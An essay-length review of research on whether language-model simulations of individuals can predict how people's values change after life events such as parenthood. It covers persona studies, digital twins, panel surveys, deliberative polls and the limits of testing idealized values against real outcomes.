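### A month or ten years

A test's result can also depend on when researchers ask. In *Happily Hopeless*, patients also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). In the first month, ratings followed similar paths for people with permanent and reversible openings. By six months, the permanent group had risen from 5.57 to 6.89, while the reversible group had slipped from 5.80 to 5.29. A simulator that predicted no difference between the groups would have seemed accurate at one month but not at six.

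In other cases, an early test may be good enough. Among the dialysis patients Riis and colleagues studied, those who had been on dialysis longer were no happier than those who had started more recently. All had been on it for at least three months, and many had probably been ill for longer, so most of the adaptation may already have happened. However, the researchers did not follow the same patients over the years, and patients who adapted badly may have been less likely to survive or volunteer.

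Response shifts don't simply grow with time either. In the review by Sawatzky and colleagues, the median recalibration effect was 0.40 standard deviations in studies lasting one to six months and 0.22 in those lasting more than a year. The two figures come from different studies, so they don't show that the shifts fade, but they give no reason to think that people's early answers are the safest to compare.

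A month after the birth is probably too soon to learn about Ruth's lasting priorities. She may be recovering physically and sleeping in two-hour stretches, so her answer could accurately describe her priorities that month without predicting those of the next ten years well. After ten years, she will have had time to settle into her new life, but the forecast would also have to account for everything else that had happened to her.

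Waiting longer can make change easier to detect. Suppose that values in the worked example drift at a steady rate, with each year's change independent of the last. The variance of real change would double from 0.09 after five years to 0.18 after ten, and a perfect simulator's correlation with measured change would rise from 0.39 to 0.51. After a month, the correlation would be about 0.05, and almost all the measured change would be error. If parenthood changes people's values abruptly and the effect then fades, the best time to detect the effect would be much earlier.

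Researchers can ask for forecasts at several dates instead of one, such as one month, one year, five years and ten years. They would need to record the forecast for each date in advance. Otherwise, a simulator's output of 2 could be counted as correct if it matched any of Ruth's four later reports. A series of forecasts would also be more useful to Ruth, because she might view an expected fall in how much she values her independence differently if it lasted a year than if it lasted until the child left home.

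Asking repeatedly gives people more chances to drop out. Of the 71 patients in the colostomy study who knew whether their operation was reversible, only 45 returned the six-month survey, and some of the others had died or become too ill. Over ten years, the mothers who stop answering might be those whose lives have become hardest. Their missing answers could make a simulator look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it had predicted those hardships.

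## How closely present simulators match human change

To be useful to Ruth, a simulator would have to use her present answers to predict how she will answer after she has a child, and its predictions would have to be closer to her later answers than her present answers are. Researchers have begun comparing language models with human data collected over time, but so far they have tested something easier or different.

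### Eleven life events

The experiment in *Do AI Personas Grow?* looks most like the test Ruth needs, because its simulated people answer a personality questionnaire before and after a life event. The researchers invented 100 people by combining two genders, five world regions and ten personality types. A language model played each person and wrote a first-person reflection on the event before answering the questions again. The main comparison covered 11 models.

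The researchers compared the simulated changes with a table of how human traits tend to change after each event, taken from a 2017 work by the psychologist Jule Specht. No real people took part. The table gives a definite direction for 27 combinations of event and trait. For example, conscientiousness should rise when people start work and fall when they retire.

Taking the median across models, the simulated people moved mostly in the expected direction on 14 of the 27 combinations and mostly in the opposite direction on the other 13, which is about what chance would produce. Every model got the direction of change in conscientiousness after retirement wrong. Typically, 64% of the simulated retirees became more conscientious and only 7% became less so.

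This may be because the models changed people in much the same way whatever the event. In the simulations, conscientiousness rose more often than it fell after each of the 11 events, including unemployment and chronic illness, while openness to experience fell more often than it rose. The models were therefore right about conscientiousness after graduation, a first job and a promotion, but wrong about it after unemployment, retirement, childbirth and chronic illness. They also changed simulated people about as often on traits for which the table gives no definite direction as on traits for which it does.

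Depending on the model, only 11.0% to 16.4% of the individual changes fell within what the researchers treat as the human range, 0.035 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This result is not as bad as it sounds, because the researchers derived the range from the *average* changes in groups of people, and individuals vary far more. If real people's changes averaged 0.09 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 8% of those changes would fall in the range, so a perfectly realistic simulation would score lower than the models did.

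The simulated people did change too uniformly. The standard deviation of their changes was typically 0.19 points, and the researchers compare this with a human figure of 0.5 to 0.8. That figure seems to describe how much people's traits differ, not how much their changes differ, but the two can be similar. If a trait has a standard deviation *s* at both times and the two sets of scores have a correlation of *r*, the changes have a standard deviation of

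*s* √(2(1 − *r*))

With *s* and *r* both at 0.7, this comes to 0.54. But some of the human spread comes from inconsistent answering, and the simulated people were very consistent. When eight models took the questionnaire twice with no event in between, trait scores moved by an average of only 0.025 to 0.080 points. The gap between 0.19 and 0.54 therefore overstates how much individuality the simulations lack.

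The researchers also checked whether changes in the simulated people's questionnaire answers went along with changes in what they would choose in ten everyday scenarios. The two were barely related, and the highest correlation for any of the eight models was 0.105. If a simulated Ruth rated her independence lower after the birth, that would be little evidence that she would also choose differently.

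All the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and stronger ones now exist, so newer simulators may do better. But even a model that got all 27 directions right would only be predicting the typical change, which the Polish migrants' results suggest is little help in predicting how individuals change.

### Fifteen waves of a British survey

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of 100 real people, picked at random from the 14,104 who took part in all 15 waves of the British survey Understanding Society between 2009 and 2024.

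The LifeMem system gives each simulated person two kinds of memory. It turns the person's survey answers about life events into sentences, stores them, and retrieves the five most relevant ones for each new question. It also trains a small add-on to the language model for each person and updates it after every survey wave, so the person's history affects every answer.

Three of the four scores measure whether the simulated answers are spread out like the human ones. The fourth compares how often people and simulated people move from one answer to another between waves, but only across the whole group. Suppose ten people who were happy to stay in their homes now want to move. If the simulator predicts this change for ten other people instead, it still gets a perfect score.

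On this score, where 0 is a perfect match, LifeMem got between 0.31 and 0.34 with three different language models. The same models got between 0.35 and 0.39 with only a demographic profile of each person, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the three. Wang and colleagues also gave events from other people's lives to a simpler system, which retrieved events but had no trained add-on. Its score became slightly worse with two of the models and clearly better with the third, so the score apparently doesn't depend much on whose life the model is simulating.

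Wang and colleagues did not include the carry-forward baseline. If their score counts people who give the same answer twice, that baseline might do very well. When a fifth of the answers change from one wave to the next, repeating everyone's last answer gives a divergence of about 0.11 by the standard formula, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible score. The comparison would be unfair to LifeMem, which was not given people's earlier answers to the questions it was tested on. But anyone simulating Ruth would have her earlier answers and would want to know whether the simulation added anything to them.

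Most of the 50 questions the researchers tracked across all the waves also concern circumstances, such as housing, work, income and caring for relatives. A simulator could predict these well without giving Ruth any useful information about her priorities. Wang and colleagues say nobody should use the simulated people for important decisions about individuals.

### The same people's later answers

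A Dutch test comes closer to checking a forecast against what the person later says. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) simulated members of a long-running panel using only information the panel had collected before 2023. They then compared the simulated answers with those the same people gave from 2023 onwards, with 500 people in each of two tasks.

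One task used the core questions that the panel repeats over the years, on subjects such as health, family, religion and politics. The best simulator matched the person's exact answer 54% of the time, compared with 48% for a model given no information about the person.

These percentages measure agreement, not skill at predicting change. For the core questions, the simulators were given people's answers to the panel's one-off surveys but not the most useful information, their earlier answers to the core questions. Jia and colleagues could have used those earlier answers as a carry-forward baseline, which predicts that each person will give the same answer as before, but their main results do not include one.

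The simulators did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst for people with unusual answers. That is discouraging for Ruth, who prizes her independence more than most women who become mothers. But the overall distributions of answers that the simulators matched best included those about politics and values, perhaps because such answers are fairly stable and the earlier surveys had touched on them.

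A 54% match is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people repeat their own answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each simulated person's accuracy by how accurately the real person reproduced the same answers two weeks later (described in Kinzinger and Hartmann, *Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues built a public dataset for this kind of scoring. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over several weeks, then repeated 88 of the questions. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, people reproduced their own answers with 81.7% accuracy. Digital twins built from the data reached 71.7%, or 88% of the human figure.

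That result should be compared with how well a model does with no information about the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann report a later evaluation of the Twin-2K-500 twins by Peng and colleagues, covering 164 outcomes. Twins built from a person's full set of answers were 74.8% accurate, compared with 73.4% for a model given no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. Nearly all the accuracy beyond chance therefore came from predicting how people in general answer. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was only 0.197, so the twins were poor at predicting who would score higher than whom.

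Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with digital twins of 500 members of a German panel. Their best versions reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 on questions the twins had not seen. Long panel histories may describe a person better than a purpose-built survey, although the two sets of questions were different. The study tested how well twins fill in missing answers, not how well they predict changes in answers.

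Park's adjustment would be just as useful for scoring change. In the earlier worked example, even a perfect simulator's correlation with measured change was only 0.39, because people answer inconsistently. A correlation of 0.20 would look weak without the adjustment, but it would be about half the maximum achievable with those questionnaires.

### Change that isn't there

Simulated people can also appear to change when nothing has happened to them. A language model usually assigns a probability to each possible answer and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same simulated person may answer differently when asked the same question again.

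Bang and colleagues measured how often answers moved from one side of a scale's midpoint to the other. Real people who answered the same political questions ten days apart crossed the midpoint in 8.1% of cases. With one language model, Qwen, several common ways of simulating respondents crossed it in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, about twice as often. With another, Gemma, almost every method crossed it less often than people did. The rate therefore depends on the model, and the results don't show that simulated people are generally fickle.

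If a model's answers vary between runs, simulating Ruth once before the birth and once after could produce a drop from 5 to 3 by chance alone. Running each simulation many times and averaging the answers would mostly solve this. Excessive consistency is harder to notice, because a simulated person who always gives the same answer looks reliable even when the answer is a stereotype. In Bang and colleagues' tests, political party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. The highest ratio came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the only closed commercial model they tested, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily help.

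Their remedy was to give each simulated person a fixed set of quirks, such as being noticeably more conservative on taxes than others in the same party. With Qwen, this lowered the rate of crossing the midpoint to 7.4%, close to the human rate. But the program draws the quirks at random, so they make a simulated population more realistic without making any member more like a particular person. The method therefore can't be used to simulate Ruth.

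Simulated people may also fail to respond to changes that did happen. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built digital twins of people who had been surveyed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the twins the date, the state of the pandemic or the main events of the time, which made almost no difference to accuracy. In the wave they examined most closely, twins that ran on Gemma 4 scored between 0.784 and 0.788 whichever information they received. The models usually recognized the dates and events in separate checks, but this knowledge hardly affected their predictions for individuals.

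A more innocent explanation is that people's answers to these questions stayed much the same during the pandemic, so knowing the date could not have improved the predictions by much. Accuracy in each wave isn't enough to test this. Zhang and Ma would have to compare how much each person's answers changed between waves with how much their twin's answers changed.

They did find that the twins were better at predicting the order of one person's answers, from high to low, than the order of different people's answers to the same question. The first task is often easy. For example, the Polish migrants and the British respondents both rated self-direction well above power on average, so a simulator that put Ruth's self-direction above her power would probably be right even with no information about her.

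### Forecasting groups and events

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Su and colleagues (2026) forecast the values of groups rather than individuals. The World Values Survey samples different people in each wave, so they sorted its Chinese and American respondents into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income, and recorded each group's most common answer to each question. They then trained language models on how those answers had changed between two waves and had the models predict the answers in the next wave, from 2017 in the United States and 2018 in China.

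On questions that had also appeared in training, the best model for the Chinese groups scored about 82 out of 100, and the best for the American groups scored about 80. Before training, and with only a description of each group, the same two models scored 60 and 54. However, the trained models were also given each group's answer from the previous wave. Copying that answer might have scored well too, but Pi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

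The most common answer is also a crude target, because a group can go from 90% agreement to 51% without changing its most common answer, and a simulator that missed the whole shift would score just as well. The members of each group also change between waves. The youngest American group in 2017 included people who had been children in the previous wave, so a change in the group's answer need not mean that anybody's values had changed.

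Unlike Zhang and Ma, Pi and colleagues found that information about events helped. For the Chinese groups, a model without special training scored 67 when given each group's earlier answers and 72 when also given three major events related to the value in question. Three randomly chosen events lowered its score to 50. This suggests that irrelevant events can make a model's predictions much worse, which matters for Ruth because most of what happens over five years will have nothing to do with how she feels about her independence.

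Language models have predicted what will happen to people better than how people will change. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a model on the life histories of about 52,000 members of a German panel and tested it on 13,121 others. Given the earlier part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted the type of the next major event 61.6% of the time, and both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time. The best conventional method reached 58.2% and 15.0%, so most of the improvement was in the timing.

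Ruth might learn something from the model about the life she would lead. For example, it reproduced the sharp drop in women's incomes after a birth and their slow recovery. It can also estimate life satisfaction from a list of events. But it does not predict values, and two women with the same sequence of jobs and births could care about different things. It also generates a single future instead of a range with probabilities, which Liu and colleagues regard as a problem to solve before anyone uses it for individuals. Researchers could combine such a model with a simulator of values, but any mistakes the model made about what happens to Ruth would carry over into her simulated values.

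### The missing comparison

The studies with data from more than one time differ mainly in what counted as a success.

| Study | Human data | What the simulator had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| *Do AI Personas Grow?* | A published table of typical trait changes | The direction of change |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 people over 15 waves | How often the group moves from one answer to another |
| Jia and colleagues | 500 people per task, from 2023 onwards | Each person's later answer |
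| Zhang and Ma | The same people during the pandemic | Each person's answers in a given wave |
| Pi and colleagues | 51 groups in the next wave of a survey | Each group's most common answer |
| Liu and colleagues | 13,121 people's life histories | What happens next, and at what age |

None of these studies tests whether a simulator predicts individual value change after an event better than the carry-forward baseline does. Nobody has run that comparison, so it is unknown whether present simulators can beat the baseline.

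Researchers could run a first version of this test with existing data. From a panel survey that repeats its questions about values, they could select women who later had a first child and give the simulator everything recorded about them before the pregnancy, including their earlier answers to the same questions. They could then score its predictions of how each woman's answers would change. To show that the simulation contributes to its accuracy, the simulator would also have to outperform both a rule that moves extreme scores toward the average and a simple statistical model that uses the typical change among new mothers.

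The main difficulty would be finding enough first-time parents. The Dutch panel had 6,276 usable members, and only a small share of them would have had a first child in any one year, so researchers would probably have to combine several panels or wait several years. They would need even more births to learn whether the simulator worked for women like Ruth, who start out caring a great deal about their independence.

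### Findings already in the training data

A language model may have learned the results that researchers use to test it, a problem they call leakage. Its training text probably includes articles reporting that people become more conscientious when they start work. If a simulated graduate becomes more conscientious in her first job, the model may be repeating the finding rather than inferring how the job would affect her.

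Leakage doesn't guarantee a good score. Psychologists had published the fall in conscientiousness after retirement years before the models in *Do AI Personas Grow?* existed, and every model still predicted a rise. Leakage is also acceptable if the aim is to advise Ruth, since a human adviser would be expected to know the research. But if a model succeeds on well-studied events because of leakage, that success would be weak evidence about the experiences where a simulation would be most useful, such as a religious conversion or an adult's first months of hearing, because few before-and-after findings exist for the model to repeat.

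Setting a cutoff date for the personal data does not prevent leakage. Jia and colleagues gave their simulators no personal data from 2023 or later, but the underlying language models had probably learned from later text. That text is unlikely to include individual Dutch people's survey answers, though it may include published averages. The risk is greater with Twin-2K-500. Toubia and colleagues put the whole dataset online, including individual answers, so later models may have trained on the answers a twin is supposed to predict.

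The World Values Survey forecasts are open to a similar doubt, because the models could have answered partly from memory. Pi and colleagues had them estimate how events before 2017 would affect Americans' values in 2017, and researchers and journalists had written about both long before the models were tested. But the models can't have memorized the results outright, because they did poorly before training when given only the country, the year and the type of person.

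Liu and colleagues cannot tell how much their model learned the income gap between men and women from the German data and how much it relied on a stereotype from its original training text. The stereotype and the data agree about income, so the prediction is right either way, but they might disagree about a woman like Ruth. A model that had learned the stereotype that mothers stop caring about their own time would predict a large drop in how much she values hers, whatever her history contained.

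Zhang and Ma recommend testing models with known training cutoffs on periods after those cutoffs. The cleanest test would be to record forecasts now and wait for people's answers. For a forecast about a five-year-old child, that takes more than five years, and by then hardly anyone will still be using the simulator. Researchers could get results sooner by testing a publicly downloadable model whose training ended several years ago on survey waves collected since. It would be a weaker simulator than the ones people now use, but researchers would know it had not been trained on the answers.

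## Whether success on real lives would carry over to idealized values

Suppose researchers record a simulator's forecasts, wait until the children are five, and find that the forecasts clearly beat the carry-forward baseline, even for women who prize their independence as Ruth does. That would be a good reason to consult the simulator about Ruth's actual later values. But the study wouldn't have tested whether the simulator can predict what she would value with full information and careful reflection.

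One compromise is to test the simulator against real outcomes without treating those outcomes as the values Ruth is looking for. Her answer of 3 may be wrong about how much independence should matter to her, but a simulator that predicted it captures something about how she changes, which might also help work out her idealized values.

### What a failed test would show

The compromise relies on an argument from predictive competence. Nobody can observe ideal Ruth, so any trust in a simulation of her must rest on other evidence. To work out what ideal Ruth would value, a simulator needs a model of how Ruth's values respond to new experiences, arguments and other people. It needs much the same model to forecast the answers she would give as an ordinary parent. If its forecasts for ordinary parents are no better than repeating their earlier answers, there is no evidence that the model is right,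 and Ruth has no reason to trust it about ideal conditions, which are further from anything researchers have observed.

A defender could reply that the simulator models good reflection well and ordinary distraction badly. A chess program that finds excellent moves may be poor at predicting what a tired beginner will play, but that doesn't make it worse at chess. Similarly, a simulator might correctly predict what Ruth would conclude after thinking carefully but fail to predict how three bad nights and criticism from her mother-in-law will affect her answers.

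That is possible, so a failed test doesn't prove that the simulator is wrong about ideal Ruth. But we know the chess program plays well because it wins games, and a simulator of reflection has no comparable measure of success, so its defender needs some other evidence.

Researchers can at least test this reply. If distraction causes the forecast errors, the forecasts should be more accurate for mothers who are rested, well informed and unhurried. Researchers could record how much the mothers sleep and how much time they have to themselves, then compare the errors. If the simulator is just as wrong about the rested mothers, distraction is a poor explanation for its errors.

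### Two simulators with the same forecast

Two simulators could both pass the test but explain the same change in values differently. For example, both might forecast that Ruth's rating for independence will fall from 5 to 3, and forecast the same fall for a thousand similar women, whose ratings do fall by that much on average. One, the learning simulator, attributes the fall to what women discover by caring for a child, such as how much it means to them to be needed. The other, the strain simulator, attributes it to lack of sleep and to relatives who expect mothers to put themselves last.

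With invented numbers, both fit the formula

later rating = 5 − *a* × care − *b* × strain

where care and strain each run from 0 to 1, and ordinary mothers score 1 on both. The learning simulator sets *a* to 2 and *b* to 0, and the strain simulator does the reverse. For an ordinary mother, both give 3.

Idealization keeps the experience of caring for a child but removes the pressure and exhaustion, so strain falls to 0. The learning simulator still gives 3, which implies that Ruth would be right to care less about her independence, while the strain simulator gives 5, in which case her present rating was already right.

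Testing more ordinary mothers wouldn't help, because their answers show only that *a* and *b* add up to 2. A simulator that set both to 1 would fit those answers just as well and would give ideal Ruth a 4. If someone thought before the test that the learning and strain simulators were equally likely to be right, they should still think so afterwards, because both gave the results the same probability.

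It also matters when the idealization removes the strain. If Paul is right about experience, a simulated Ruth who never lost sleep may not know what parenthood is like. It might be better to let her live through the five hard years and then rest before answering. The strain simulator would then have to predict whether her old values return with rest, and checking its forecasts for tired mothers doesn't test whether it can do so.

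Researchers have found a similar gap between prediction and explanation in physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the solar systems they looked at.

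Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that such a model can learn to predict orbits in two ways. Given a long stretch of a planet's past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as Kepler did, but given only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong answer, but someone who knew the law of gravity could work out the new orbit. Idealization similarly changes Ruth's circumstances, but nobody has an established law of value change to compare a simulator with.

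### Mothers under less strain

Real mothers are not all equally tired or equally pressured, so researchers can look for groups about which the two simulators disagree.

| | Learning simulator | Strain simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Usual strain (1) | 3 | 3 |
| Half the usual strain (0.5) | 3 | 4 |
| No strain (0) | 3 | 5 |

If mothers under half the usual strain answered 3.5 on average, both simulators would be wrong about them. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 would fit both groups and give ideal Ruth a score of 4.

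Parental leave would be a useful comparison. Longer leave probably reduces strain, but it also gives a mother more time with her child. If she learns more in that time, the learning simulator should forecast a larger fall in her rating, and the strain simulator a smaller one. But women who choose long leave may already care less about independence. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing mothers who gave birth just before a country's longer leave took effect with those who gave birth just after. They could also offer randomly chosen new mothers paid help at night, which would change how much the mothers slept without much changing their days with the child.

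Social pressure is harder to study. Bardi and colleagues describe research by Kohn and Schooler in which people with autonomy at work tended to value self-direction, while those without it tended to value conformity. The researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so self-selection could explain the pattern. A comparison of mothers in traditional and less traditional towns would have the same weakness. Comparing mothers with fathers doesn't separate the effects of caring for a child from those of social pressure, since mothers often do more of the caring and also face more of the pressure. Lönnqvist's finding that conservation values rose among mothers but not fathers therefore fits both explanations.

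These comparisons may need large samples. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers need about 63 mothers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. They need about 390 per group to detect a difference of 0.2 points, which is closer to the average changes that longitudinal studies have found.

Even a clear result would cover only the levels of strain that real mothers experience. Extending it to no strain assumes that the relationship continues in a straight line. If values recover only when someone is almost free of strain, the simulator that fits mothers under half the usual strain could still be wrong about ideal Ruth.

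Language models may also tend to pick the shallower of two explanations of a person's choices. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models a user who always preferred, for example, assistants that were both formal and committed to avoiding harm. The researchers then separated the two qualities and asked which option the user would choose. On average, the models followed the moral value rather than the superficial feature only 30% of the time. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised that share, but it stayed below half.

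The earlier choices fitted either explanation, so a model that inferred the user liked formality wasn't necessarily wrong. But a simulator built on such a model could learn that mothers rate independence lower and attribute this to the most conspicuous feature of their lives.

### A weekend of better conditions

Some improvements in people's circumstances are easy to make, such as those in Sobel's ice-cream tasting. Social scientists have tried more ambitious improvements in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In these polls, a representative sample of people state their political opinions, receive balanced information, discuss the issues, and then state their opinions again.

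*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. They read briefing materials checked by people with opposing views, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without the briefings or discussions.

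The parties had been extremely polarized on 26 of the proposals. On 20 of these, their average ratings moved significantly closer together, while the control group hardly changed. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the 26 ratings into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and measured them again ten months later.

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
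|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

By then, much of the change had faded, and the weekend seemed to have had no lasting effect on these scores compared with the control group. The carry-forward baseline would have missed the average immigration score by 1.17 points at the end of the weekend, but by only 0.33 points ten months later. A forecaster that predicts people's ordinary later opinions well can therefore still do badly at predicting their opinions under better conditions.

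Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't undermine the poll, because the poll is meant to find out what people think just after weighing the arguments. That is reasonable if the aim is to advise a government. If the aim is to test a simulator, people will again disagree about which answers count, since someone who prefers idealized values would give more weight to the answers from Dallas.

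The poll measured opinions about policies, which can change without any change in basic values. A voter who learns that a visa program works differently than she assumed may turn against it for the same reasons she used to support it. *DeliberationBench*, a 2026 proposal to use deliberative polls as a standard for how chatbots should influence people, also notes that deliberation reduces polarization on complex policies, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to identity. Whether to become a mother is probably closer to a symbolic issue of this kind than to a complex policy question.

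The two-simulator problem also applies to the weekend. People may have changed their minds because they heard good arguments or because they had come to like their group. NORC, which recruited the participants, reports in *America in One Room* that Democrats' positive feelings toward Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' toward Democrats by 14. Confidential questionnaires would have reduced the pressure to agree, but not the influence of affection. In earlier polls that separated information from discussion, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This shows that "more information" and "more information and discussion" are different idealizations, but not why discussion changed people's opinions.

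Reflecting with a chatbot instead of a group may influence people's values in its own way. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a 2026 study that used Schwartz's questionnaire, found that people who worked through other people's dilemmas with a language model temporarily shifted toward values that concern a person's own interests. If Ruth spent a month thinking about parenthood this way and her rating for independence rose, the method might have caused the increase.

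### Predicting the weekend

Deliberative polls offer a rare chance to compare a calculation of better-informed opinion with real people's answers. In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) made this comparison using a statistical method that estimates how political knowledge affects opinions, then uses that estimate to calculate what the public would think if it knew more. The method and a deliberative poll gave broadly similar results for the same respondents. This is encouraging, but the study compared estimates for the public as a whole, in which many individual shifts cancelled out.

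Language models did worse in *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026), which simulated America in One Room participants from 13 demographic details and gave the simulated participants the briefings. On five questions about the opposing party, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points out of 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile by 0.50 points. Three other models' simulated participants became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants, and a fifth model's barely changed.

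When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, the simulated people became 0.75 points less hostile in both models tested. That is a larger change than a weekend of deliberation produced in the real people. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they received only the briefings, without the discussion, and newer models are available.

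*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, by Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), used newer models and added discussion. It simulated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, using 498 people's records from the first survey. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they studied the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

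Three of the six models came statistically close to the real figure at one stage, then missed it at the next. For example, GPT-6-luna started at 69.5% and fell to 63.3% after reading summaries of the arguments. That was close to the real 59.3%, so checking only this stage would have made the model look accurate, even though the real participants' figure had risen to that level. After the simulated discussion, the model's figure fell to 45.0%, which no longer matched the real one.

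Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which the simulated people never saw what the others had said. Its final figures differed from those in the discussion version by at most nine percentage points, so matching the final result would have been weak evidence that a model could predict what people learn from one another. As with the earlier poll, the simulation left out parts of the real event, which included expert presentations and moderators.

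### Better-informed patients

Patient decision aids improve the conditions for a more personal choice. They are booklets, videos or websites that explain the treatment options and how likely each outcome is, and help patients consider which outcomes matter most to them. Researchers can test an aid by giving it to randomly chosen patients and comparing their knowledge and choices with those of patients who receive only the usual advice.

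Suppose 60 of 100 patients with worn knees who get the usual advice choose the treatment that best fits their stated priorities, compared with 75 of 100 who use the aid (invented figures). A simulator of idealized values should be able to predict that difference, and ideally which patients would choose differently with the aid. Predicting only the choices of patients who had the usual advice would not show that it can predict the effect of better information.

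Such a trial usually takes the patients' priorities as given, so it measures whether a choice fits those priorities, not whether the priorities are right. Its advantage over a political poll is that the patients go on to live with the treatment they chose, and researchers can ask them months later whether their priorities have changed. A simulator could then be tested against both the informed choice and the later values of the same person.

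### Where observation stops

Someone in Dallas with good health insurance could listen to an uninsured person, but she had no experience of being uninsured. A patient who has read about knee surgery hasn't experienced it, and once she has the operation, she can't find out what the next five years would have been like without it. If Ruth spent a month with other people's babies and questioned twenty mothers, she would learn a lot, but she still wouldn't have lived as a mother or as a childless woman of fifty.

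If a simulator correctly predicted what she thought after the first month, that would be some reason to trust its prediction for a second month of the same kind, since the extrapolation is modest. Predicting what she would think after living both lives is different, because nobody has ever lived two lives and there are no partial results to extend. Sobel's doubts about whether one person could compare lives in this way also apply to a simulated person, however well the simulator has done on polls and patients.

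Developers could at least find out how much a verdict depends on guesswork by building several simulators based on different explanations of value change, keeping those that pass every available test, and comparing their scores for ideal Ruth. If those scores ranged from 3 to 5, as they do for the learning and strain simulators, Ruth would know that the evidence from real lives had not settled the question.
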